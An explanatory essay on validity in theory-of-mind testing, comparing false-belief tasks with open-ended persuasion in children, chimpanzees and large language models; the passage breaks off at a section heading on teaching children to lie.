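# Internal and external validity in testing theory of mind: why false-belief tasks and open-ended persuasion disagree

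## Theory of mind and the kinds of validity a test can have

Theory of mind is the ability to understand, predict or influence behaviour by way of mental states such as beliefs and desires. People use it to work out why a friend has gone quiet, or what to say to a nervous passenger. Psychologists have tested it for more than forty years in children, adults and apes, and in the 2020s researchers began testing it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some tests are short puzzles with one right answer and every detail controlled by the experimenter. Others are open-ended tasks, such as persuading a stranger, which are much more like the situations where people need the ability. The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same subject. Explaining why requires terms for the ability itself and for the ways a conclusion drawn from a score can be wrong.

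The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who worked with chimpanzees. They applied it to any creature, human or not, that attributes states such as wanting, knowing and believing to itself and others. They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe a belief or a purpose directly, so an observer has to infer it, and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do.

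Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videos of a man struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not accidentally reveal the answer. Sarah was right on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the man had to take cement blocks off a box before he could move it.

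Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they acknowledged that the result could not settle the matter. Sarah had spent her life reaching and climbing for things, so she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, without considering what the man wanted. They called this rival explanation associationism and accepted part of it, suggesting that expectations rest on associations in familiar situations and on theories in new ones.

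Much of the later research used the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. Wimmer and Perner introduced it in 1983, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the best-known version in 1985. In that version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location and ignored what Sally believes.

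A problem like Sarah's arises here too. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that a child could answer "the basket" by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which doesn't mention beliefs.

### Predicting a mind and changing one

Sally's story requires only a prediction, and in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) criticize researchers for treating prediction as the main purpose of theory of mind since 1978. They compare this to thinking that a theory of cooking is useful mostly for guessing what will come out of the kitchen. People also use what they know about minds to change them, by teaching, consoling, flattering, misleading and persuading. Planning theory of mind means using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change those states.

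Persuading someone to change their diet is a good everyday example, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it. Suppose Maria wants her brother Tom to give up meat. A cousin who eats out with Tom every week can predict that he will order the steak, but even an excellent prediction doesn't help Maria, who needs to know why he keeps ordering it. If Tom already cares about animals but believes that vegan cooking takes an hour every evening, a twenty-minute recipe will do more to persuade him than footage from a slaughterhouse. If he instead loves cooking, doesn't care about animals and worries about the climate, the recipe won't help, but figures on emissions might.

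The cousin needs only associative theory of mind, which means predicting behaviour from learned regularities. Maria needs causal theory of mind, which means representing Tom's beliefs and desires as the causes of what he eats. The difference shows when someone intervenes. People who shop at the organic grocer's may well eat less meat, so finding Tom there would be a reason to expect a change in his diet, but dragging him there would not change it.

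Ho and colleagues make the same point with an office worker, Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park, so his using that door strongly suggests that he is heading south. One day the truck is in the south car park, but Harold wrongly believes it is in the north one. If his friend Grace urged him to use the south door, he would walk out and turn north. She should instead tell him to look out of the south window, because seeing the truck will correct his false belief. In the notation of causal inference, P(goes south | uses south door) is high, while P(goes south | do(uses south door)) is low. The *do* means that someone brought the event about rather than just observed it. Planning requires probabilities with *do*, which a purely associative model lacks.

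Maria also differs from the child who hears about Sally because she is part of the scene. The false-belief task is spectatorial, meaning that the subject judges a scene without taking part in it. The child cannot ask Sally anything, and the child's answer doesn't affect what Sally does next. Maria can ask her brother Tom why he eats meat, but she first has to notice that she doesn't know. She then has to judge when she has heard enough to start arguing, and if she opens clumsily, Tom may no longer want to talk about it.

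Psychологists' tests do not always combine social interaction with causal understanding of other minds. In the "strange stories" task, which Moore and colleagues discuss in their 2026 paper, children explain why a character bluffed or spoke sarcastically. A good explanation has to cite mental states as reasons, but the child does not interact with the character. In "active helping" tasks, a child helps an adult who is struggling to open one of two boxes. The child does interact with the adult, but Moore and colleagues think these tasks do not test a causal understanding of the adult's mind. They think persuasion combines the two most clearly, because the persuader has to choose what to say based on its likely effect on a particular listener.

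Successful persuasion doesn't prove that the persuader planned in this way. Ho and colleagues explain that people also influence each other by habit, repeating whatever has worked before without any model of why it works. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may come to use it more often without considering what he thinks. Maria might have a speech about factory farming that has already converted three friends. If it converts Tom as well, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether she thought about him at all.

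Ho and colleagues expect planning to matter most when the goal is new or when some constraint rules out the usual moves. Suppose Grace must get Harold to the truck without alerting their colleague Luke. She might announce that there are free T-shirts in the south car park, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke does not. That move is unlikely to be among those that have worked for her before. But their article is a review, and its central argument is about what planning requires in principle. They list as an unanswered question how to tell, in an actual case, whether someone who changed another person's mind used theory of mind or a habit.

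### Internal, external and construct validity

Telling those explanations apart is a problem of validity, which psychologists and education researchers had written about well before anyone spoke of theory of mind. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity. Internal validity is how far a study's design supports the claim that one thing, and not another, caused the result. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, materials and tasks. Campbell and Stanley applied both concepts to sixteen research designs in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). They regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret any experiment, and they thought no study could ever completely settle the question of external validity.

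An invented example shows how the questions differ. A school wants to know whether lessons in perspective-taking make pupils more persuasive. One class of fourteen-year-olds spends two weeks practising how to find out what a listener believes and wants, while a parallel class has its ordinary English lessons. Each pupil then has ten minutes to persuade a younger pupil to sign up for a week of vegetarian lunches. The trained class persuades 15 of its 25 listeners, and the other class persuades 10 of 25.

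Something other than the lessons may have made the difference. The trained class may contain most of the debating club, or it may have held its conversations the morning after a television documentary about slaughterhouses, while the other class held theirs before it aired. Each of these is a confound, a factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, give the textbook example of education and income, which rise together, though a third factor, such as the social standing of a person's family, may be raising both.

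The documentary example resembles a real classroom study from 1940, described by Campbell and Stanley, in which a researcher named Collier had students read Nazi propaganda. France fell while they were reading it, and their attitudes changed. Campbell and Stanley thought the fall of France was a more likely cause than the propaganda, though they add in a note that Collier's design was sounder than a bare before-and-after comparison. They called this kind of confound "history", one of eight classes on their list. Others include the effect of taking a test twice and different sorts of people dropping out of the groups being compared.

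The school can deal with much of this by drawing lots to decide which pupils get the lessons, so that the debaters have an equal chance of landing in either group, and by holding all the conversations on the same day. Even then, if the shyest of the trained pupils stay at home that day, the groups are no longer alike. This is one reason Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, treat validity as a property of inferences, not designs, which makes phrases like "an internally valid study" shorthand. A randomised experiment can still lead to a false conclusion, and the same experiment can support one conclusion well and another badly.

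Suppose the school has ruled out every confound it can think of. It has learned something about fourteen-year-olds who talk to younger children, face to face, about lunch. External validity concerns whether the lessons would also help an adult persuade another adult to get vaccinated, in person or by text message. It also concerns whether the result would hold with a different measure. Signing a form is easy, and counting the vegetarian lunches the listeners ate might give a different result.

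Finally, suppose the head teacher reports that the lessons improved the pupils' theory of mind, an ability nobody can see. Construct validity is how far a score measures the ability it is said to measure, and the score here is a count of signatures. A pupil may have earned a signature by asking what the listener was worried about and answering that worry, or by being popular, pestering people, or reciting an alarming statistic. If the lessons mostly made pupils more confident, they could have caused the extra signatures, and could do the same in every school in the country, but the head teacher would still be wrong about theory of mind.

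The idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show in their test performance. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no interpretation, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety can be disputed, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. In further imagined findings, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The argument depends on all these correlations together, the near-zero ones as much as the high ones, because anxiety would produce the whole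 pattern and ambition would not.

The head teacher could run a similar check. If the signatures reflect theory of mind, they should go to pupils who asked questions and used different arguments on different listeners, and they should have little to do with popularity. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note that people who say a model "has" theory of mind may mean either that its answers match human answers or that it reaches them by the same computation. They compare this with the mirror test, in which a child who sees a red dot on her forehead in a mirror, and touches her own forehead, counts as recognising herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead when its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this would be no reason to doubt that the children recognise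 themselves. So a score can have good construct validity for one kind of test-taker and very little for another, which matters a great deal when researchers give a language model a test designed for four-year-olds.

Campbell and Stanley warned that internal and external validity are "frequently at odds", since a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other, though how far researchers must choose between them is disputed. The school could replace the younger pupils with an actor who has one particular worry about vegetarian food and is told to sign only when a pupil addresses it. Popularity and pestering would then not win a signature, so a signature would be decent evidence that the pupil had found out what the actor believed. But real listeners are seldom like that, and a pupil who does badly with the actor may do very well in the canteen. In their 2026 experiments, Moore and colleagues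 found a similar contrast in o3, an OpenAI language model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It failed a controlled test of planning with mental states but still persuaded people well.

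## What a false-belief task controls, and how it can be passed without understanding belief

The false-belief task is among the most controlled tests of theory of mind, and most details of the Sally story rule out some other way of getting the right answer. The most important detail is that Sally is wrong about where the marble is. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, Sally would look for it there, and a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes. A true belief leads to the same prediction as the facts, so only a false belief can show which of the two the child is using. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers made this point in 1978, in their comments on Premack and Woodruff's work with the chimpanzee Sarah.

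Wimmer and Perner built their 1983 experiment on this idea. They told children aged three to nine two stories of the same form. In one, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a different cupboard. To pass, a child had to point to the original place in both stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds did, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. If the youngest children had been guessing between the two places, about a quarter of them would have passed by luck. Instead, they consistently pointed to where the object really was.

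In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used dolls to act out the simpler Sally story for 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing children aged about four and a half on average. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, compared with about one in seven children in each of the other groups. The autistic children had higher average scores than the children with Down's syndrome on tests of verbal and non-verbal ability, so general learning disability is a poor explanation for the difference.

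Each child also answered two control questions, about where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning. These checked whether the child had noticed the move and remembered how the story began. Every child in the study answered both correctly, including the sixteen who failed the belief question.

Those questions help to interpret a failure, but they help much less with a pass. A child could correctly answer "the basket" just by naming the first place in the story, or by assuming that people in stories are always mistaken. In the true-belief version, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is "the box" and both habits give the wrong one.

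Another worry, which the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe explains in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, is that the Sally story might be hard for reasons unrelated to Sally's mind. The child has to remember an outdated version of the scene while knowing that the scene has changed. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik devised the false-photograph task, which has the same difficulty but doesn't involve beliefs. Sally takes a Polaroid of a ball in its original place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture before seeing the picture. Autistic children did well on photographs but failed on beliefs, which supports the 1985 interpretation. Typical three-year-olds struggled with both. So the same wrong answer about Sally may come from a specific difficulty with beliefs in one group and a more general one in another.

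### Rules that give the right answer

Even with these controls, a child can pass by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Josef Perner, who had co-written the 1983 study, and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that the fifteen-month-old infants in one experiment might know only this rule about behaviour. The infants had looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its real location than when she reached for the place where she had last seen it, as though they expected her to act on a false belief. The rule also gives the right answer in the true-belief version, because if Sally watches the move, she last saw the marble in the box.

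One reply is that the rule covers very little. It doesn't apply to a child who predicts that a friend will expect sweets in a sweet tube that holds pencils, since the friend has never seen the contents. That child needs a second rule about packaging, and probably a third about what people do after someone misinforms them, whereas the idea of a false belief covers all three cases. This argument is fair for a child who passes many different tasks but weak for a child who has passed only one, and a critic can always add another rule.

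A better answer is to design a test where no rule learned from watching others would help. In the "goggles experiment", chimpanzees first handled barriers that looked opaque from a distance, and found that they could see through one of them up close. They then had to judge whether a person behind each barrier could see. The barriers looked alike from where the chimpanzees stood, so the chimpanzees had to apply their own earlier experience to the person. They succeeded when competing with the person for food but not when following the person's gaze.

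Another shortcut works only because the usual story has two boxes. A child may reason that Maxi didn't see the chocolate being moved, so he doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong box. With two boxes, the wrong box is the empty one, which is the correct answer to the test. A third box means there are two wrong boxes, so the shortcut no longer gives a single answer. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that researchers who used three boxes concluded that children do not reliably understand false beliefs until they are six or seven, whereas earlier work had put the age at about four.

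A child using the same shortcut should fail a true-belief task. If Maxi watches the chocolate being moved, goes out and comes back, he can no longer see it, so the child should expect him to look in the wrong box. Some children who pass the false-belief version do fail this one. But the difficulty disappeared when other psychologists modified the true-belief task, perhaps because the original question was so easy that children suspected a trick. These failures are therefore weaker evidence for the shortcut than they first looked, though the point about two boxes still holds.

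Paul Bloom and Tim German were more concerned about failures on the false-belief task than about passes that come too easily. In 2000, they gave two reasons to stop using it as a test of theory of mind. First, passing takes more than theory of mind. The child must follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the marble being moved, remember both locations, understand the question, and resist answering with the marble's actual location. Second, a child can have a theory of mind and still fail. Toddlers too young to pass already pretend, draw other people's attention to things, and copy what an adult was trying to do, even when the adult failed.

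Defenders of the task had a good reply to the first point. A meta-analysis of 178 studies, published the following year, found that easier versions raised scores, but that preschoolers still went from below chance to above chance as they grew older, across countries and task versions. If the extra demands were the whole problem, removing them should have erased that change. The second point is harder to dispute, and defenders can mostly accept it. The task tests whether someone can separate a belief from the facts, which is one part of theory of mind, and Bloom and German themselves thought it an ingenious test of that part. Anyone who accepts this should hesitate to conclude that a child or a computer program has no theory of mind because it failed the task.

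### Language models and the bag of popcorn

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave false-belief tasks to eleven language models. The first version of the paper attracted a lot of attention in February 2023 because GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's best available model, seemed to do as well as nine-year-olds.

One of the tasks resembled the Sally story. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. The model had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and it chose "chocolate" with 99% probability. When the sentence described Sam opening the bag and looking in, the model chose "popcorn".

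Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 kept choosing "chocolate" after small changes to the story that should have changed the answer.

| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | GPT-3.5's probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
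| Sam cannot read | Nothing that depends on the label | 98% |
| A friend she trusts told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

The answers also depended on wording. For the transparent bag, when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating rather than what she believes, "popcorn" was a more likely ending than "chocolate", at 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported the opposite, and traced the error to a stray double space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" more likely.

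Ullman also altered a version of the Sally story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 chose the basket with 99% probability, although Mark had put the cat in the box. This item is a little unfair because, in its last line, neither man knows what happened while they were away, so a reader might wonder whether someone else had moved the cat. Still, the box is clearly the better guess, and a model would choose the basket if it had learned that people in these stories look in the wrong place.

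Kosinski responded to critics and reviewers by making the test much stricter. In the final version, each of the 40 tasks has a false-belief story and three true-belief stories that differ from it as little as possible. In the true-belief versions of the popcorn bag story, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag and she believes it. All four stories also appear with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories has two prompts, one about the real contents and one about what Sam believes, and a model has to get all sixteen right to solve the task.

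The all-or-nothing rule matters because a model can score well while ignoring Sam completely. Suppose a model always identifies what is in the bag and gives the same answer when asked what Sam believes. It gets all eight prompts about the contents right, and six of the eight about belief, because Sam is right in six of the stories. That makes 14 out of 16, or 88%. A model that always repeats the label gets 12, and one that always treats Sam as mistaken gets 10. Under Kosinski's rule, none of the three solves a single task.

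GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added true-belief controls. GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%. Kosinski compared that result with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but those children were scored less strictly.

A good deal of GPT-3.5's early success did not depend on what the character knew, though this criticism applies much less to GPT-4. But a small extension of Perner and Ruffman's kind of rule gives the right answer to all sixteen prompts in the popcorn story: "People say what they saw, or else what someone they trust told them, or else what the label says." Kosinski's controls therefore rule out crude shortcuts but don't establish whether a model treats a belief as something that causes behaviour.

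Ullman and Kosinski also disagreed about how much a failure should count. Ullman compared the model to a machine that gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails on 213 × 261. The failure on larger numbers shows that the machine lacks a method for multiplying, whatever its average score. Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a failure can have irrelevant causes. Children from poor families once failed an intelligence-test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. Similarly, GPT-3.5 might have failed on the transparent bag because it had a poor grasp of transparency.

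Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested that suggestion by changing the transparent-bag story one step at a time. They found that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Many of the errors went away when the story spelled out such steps, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in their review, *Understanding Large Language Models*. Bloom and German's first reason applies here, with common sense about plastic bags as the extra demand. The errors still count partly against the models, since knowing what people can see is a large part of knowing what they believe, but they are not enough to conclude that the models have no theory of mind.

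Hu and colleagues, Ullman among them, later conceded that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not nearly as badly as the models did. Researchers had simply assumed that people would find these stories trivial, so the paper recommended measuring human performance on each new variation.

### Familiar stories

A language model has almost certainly seen the Sally story many times, whereas a four-year-old who hears it probably has not come across it before. The model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, including psychology papers and textbooks that give the task along with its answer. It may therefore pass in a way that Wimmer and Perner did not have to worry about with children. It may recall the story itself, or it may recall the outline, in which an object is moved while its owner is away and the answer is the original location, and fit new names into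 it.

Using new stories addresses the possibility that a model has memorised particular stories, but does less to address the possibility that it has memorised their outline. Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write the tasks from scratch, with different characters and settings. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, argue that a convincing test needs radically different patterns from those in the existing literature, as well as new details. Kosinski argues that a model using a memorised outline would still have to adapt it to three true-belief versions and four reversals. This is a good argument if the model has learned only the false-belief outline, but the true-belief controls are also in the literature, so the model could have learned those too.

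Publishing a new test also makes it less informative, because later models may be trained on its examples. Hu and colleagues describe a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds a row whenever someone finds a mistake. It will fail less and less often without ever learning to multiply. A company that keeps training its model on the examples people complain about could get the same result, and outsiders who can't inspect the training data would find it hard to tell. For this reason, Ullman decided not to publish a systematic generator of variations, and apologised in a footnote for the examples the paper already included.

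On the standard tasks, strong models now score about as well as people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared two families of models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did at least as well as the people on false beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann mention the objection that GPT-4 had probably seen many of those items in training. They also mention that it scored about ten percentage points below people on a dataset other researchers built from scratch. GPT-4's successors are far more capable in general. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, roughly matched people in one game of anticipating an opponent and beat them in another.

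Some reported scores are much lower. In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories with many entrances, exits, messages and moved objects, and GPT-4o got only 9% right on the hardest set. But the program searched for stories that models get wrong, so the 9% reflects how well the search worked as much as how well the model handles typical stories.

### What the models are doing

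Language models that score high on false-belief tasks may do so because ordinary patterns in language carry most of the information needed to pass. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying whether the character saw the object move, which place the story mentioned first and last, and whether the final sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it there.

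Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model got 74.5% right and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 613 people who had read the same stories got 82.7%. The sample left out the leading closed models, so these results are weak evidence about the best AI of 2026. They are more useful as evidence about people. If people relied only on the word patterns that these models pick up, then knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve a prediction of people's answers that already uses a model's probabilities. For all 41 models, it improved the prediction a great deal.

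Both people and models were also more likely to choose the old, incorrect place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was about as large as the average effect across the models. English speakers often say that someone thinks something when they suspect it isn't true. A reader can pick up that hint without following the story, so the wording of a false-belief question can give away part of the answer.

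The wording of a question can give away a lot, as Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) show in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They followed several models through training, including Olmo2 13b, one of the best performers among the 41. After its first stage of training, Olmo2 13b beat chance on false-belief stories if the question contained "thinks", and fell below chance if it didn't. Later training improved its answers to questions without "thinks". But when Rivière and colleagues asked where the character who had *moved* the object "thinks" it is, the model leaned towards the old place, even though that character knows the new one. This repeats, across 192 passages, the result Ullman got three years earlier with the story of Mark and the cat.

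Olmo2 13b could usually identify where the object was at the start and end of the story, so it passed the memory and reality questions that Baron-Cohen and colleagues used to check that a child had followed the story. But it did badly when asked who had put the object in its original location, the fact that explains why that character has a false belief. The traditional control questions work only if anyone who can answer them has understood the events in between, and this model had not.

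Looking inside a model is a more direct way to find out how it works. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B. It has 1,920 attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next word. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw a food truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. They then copied the output of a single head from one prompt into the other and measured how far the answer shifted. If changing one head moves the answer from the new street towards the old one, that head helps to cause the answer.

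One group of attention heads, around the thirtieth of the model's 48 layers, responded to whether Alice's belief matched the facts, regardless of the answer. A second group, in later layers, retrieved the name of the correct street. When both the belief's status and the answer changed, the sum of the two groups' separate effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the combined effect.

Sahin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Zaitchik's photographs and with computer code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. A copied list can be out of date in much the same way as Alice's belief, but the code involves no believer. The model relied on largely the same heads in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code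 and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Adding the signal that marked a photograph as outdated to a story about a belief pushed the model's answer towards the other location at least as strongly as the belief signal did. Transfer in the other directions was weaker. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph questions and 36% of the code signal's effect on code questions.

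This makes simple recall of Sally stories an unlikely explanation, because Python lists don't appear in them. It also means that, for this model, the false-photograph task no longer works as the control Zaitchik designed. Autistic children passed it but failed the false-belief task, which suggested that the belief task measured something extra. In Qwen, both tasks draw on a shared mechanism for detecting that a record no longer matches the world.

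### Does a general mechanism count against theory of mind?

In the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs or maps. Many neuroscientists take this as a sign that people have machinery specialised for thinking about minds. If they are right, and if having a theory of mind means using the computation that people use, then a system that passes false-belief tasks by detecting any mismatch between a representation and reality does not have a theory of mind.

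But people may also use a general mechanism. Three-year-olds have trouble with outdated photographs as well as false beliefs, and some researchers suspect that attention and memory account for part of the brain region's response. It would also be strange to require every part of an ability to be unique to it. An accountant can do tax with the same arithmetic she uses for cooking. Understanding a false belief requires noticing that it differs from the facts, and people might notice this with the same mechanism they use for outdated photographs.

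It is more useful to ask how the model detects the mismatch. A photograph goes out of date when something changes after it is taken, and nothing anyone says will update it, whereas a belief can change when its owner sees something, hears from a friend, or draws a conclusion. In one of Sahin and colleagues' stories, Alice dyes her hair and either hides from her friend Jennifer or phones to tell her. To get both versions right, the model has to account for how the phone call changes what Jennifer will say. The heads in the study signal the result of that step, but the step itself could be a real grasp of how people form beliefs or just a rule about phone calls.

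The study doesn't settle which. Sahin and colleagues worked mostly on one model, with only selected checks in a second, and used three simple story templates. They say that failing to find a mechanism specific to beliefs doesn't show that none exists. They haven't yet tried stories in which a character receives several reports in a row, some wrong, or in which two characters hold different outdated beliefs about the same object. Those cases would help show whether the model tracks what changes a particular person's mind, which someone planning to persuade that person also has to know.

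## How well test scores predict social behaviour in people

Psychologists designed the false-belief task and similar tests for children, so children are the natural group in which to check whether scores predict behaviour outside the laboratory. If the tests measure an ability that people use with one another, children who score well should interact with others differently from children who score poorly.

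Theory-of-mind test scores predict social behaviour to a small extent. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (Virginia Slaughter and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies of 2,096 children aged two to ten. Classmates and teachers rated the children's popularity anonymously, according to the University of Queensland's announcement of the result. Children with higher theory-of-mind scores tended to be more popular, with a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

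If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of the children in the top half on the test are also in the top half for popularity, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.30 for girls (about 60%) and 0.12 for boys (about 54%). These correlations are too weak for a teacher to pick out the popular children in a class from their test scores.

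Other kinds of social behaviour give similar figures. Imuta, Henry and colleagues, in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children and found a correlation of 0.19 with helpful and kind behaviour. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23 with lying. The correlation was about the same for selfish lies as for kind ones, according to Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*. The link with lying is mildly encouraging for the tests, because if high scorers were just obedient children who try hard for adults, they should lie less.

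Poor measurement makes these correlations look smaller than they are. The reliability of a measure is, roughly, how well two scores for the same child agree. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(reliability of the test × reliability of the other measure). If both reliabilities were 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.32, which would still account for only about 10% of the variation in popularity.

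A correlation of any size also leaves the cause open. One possible cause is executive function, the set of skills for holding things in mind and resisting impulses. A child needs these skills to avoid answering with the real location of Sally's marble, and Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, found a moderate association between executive function and false-belief understanding across 102 studies. Children who can resist impulses are probably also nicer to play with. *Does Preschool Executive Function Predict Social, Health and Behavioral Outcomes?*, a set of meta-analyses covering 115 studies, found that preschoolers with better executive function are slightly better liked and more helpful, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.28 for social outcomes of this kind. Executive function could therefore produce some of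 the link between theory of mind and popularity. Popularity could also improve theory of mind, since popular children get more practice at working out what others think.

### Persuading a puppet, a mother and a cake-cutter

Popularity depends on many things besides understanding minds. Persuasion is closer to what the tests are supposed to measure, and psychologists have studied it in children for more than twenty years. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) reviews the main studies. In 2000, Karen Bartsch and Kamala London had children aged 4 to 12 choose the best argument for persuading a character's mother to buy a pet or a toy. Children who did better on theory-of-mind tasks were better at choosing an argument that fitted what the listener thought.

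Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) made the task more like a conversation. Children aged 3 to 8 tried to talk a hand puppet into eating broccoli or brushing its teeth, and the puppet refused up to three times, each time stating a belief that justified the refusal. Children with higher false-belief scores produced more kinds of argument. Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman (2018) added harder tests and extended the work to children as old as 12, including deaf and autistic children, many of whom pass theory-of-mind tests later than other children. Children who understood that people can hide their feelings produced a wider variety of arguments, both when persuading someone for that person's own good and when trying to get something for themselves.

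These results are consistent with each other, though they come from different tasks. *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument* is consistent with them too, since false-belief understanding predicted whether its 253 participants, aged four to eight, used a parent's beliefs to persuade the parent. But the agreement is less impressive given what the researchers counted as persuasion. In Barajas and colleagues' own experiment, for example, 143 children were told to imagine a birthday party where they had already eaten a slice of cake and only one was left. Each child had to persuade their friend's mother to give them the last slice. An experimenter played the mother and asked for another argument up to three times.

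The children earned up to three points for giving different arguments and up to four for the quality of their best one. "Please, can you give it to me?" scored half a point. "My mother is not going to serve dinner for me" scored two because it was about the child's own material needs. Praising the mother's cooking scored the full four because it was about her and appealed to her feelings.

The scale therefore gives extra credit for thinking about the listener's mind. A correlation between that score and a theory-of-mind test is partly a correlation between two theory-of-mind tests. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that this is common in the field. The mother also never gave anyone the cake, so the experiment can't show which arguments would have worked. A child who pleads may be very persuasive in real life and still score badly on this scale.

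Moore and colleagues complain instead that many persuasion tasks for children offer a choice between a few ready-made arguments and are too simple to reveal differences between adults. That is a fair criticism of Bartsch and London's task, but less so of the puppet and cake tasks, in which children had to come up with their own arguments.

In the cake experiment, Barajas and colleagues gave the children two kinds of test. One was about what people know and believe, and included a harder Sally story in which Anne doesn't realise that Sally is watching her move the marble. The other was about feelings, such as how someone will feel on receiving a medicine box that secretly contains sweets. The scores on feelings predicted persuasion, but the test of knowledge and belief, which is closest to the classic false-belief task, added nothing to the prediction. That is awkward for anyone who relies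 on false-belief tasks. Understanding beliefs may still matter, because when two predictors overlap, a regression can credit what they share to whichever one the researchers measured better.

### Teaching honest children to lie

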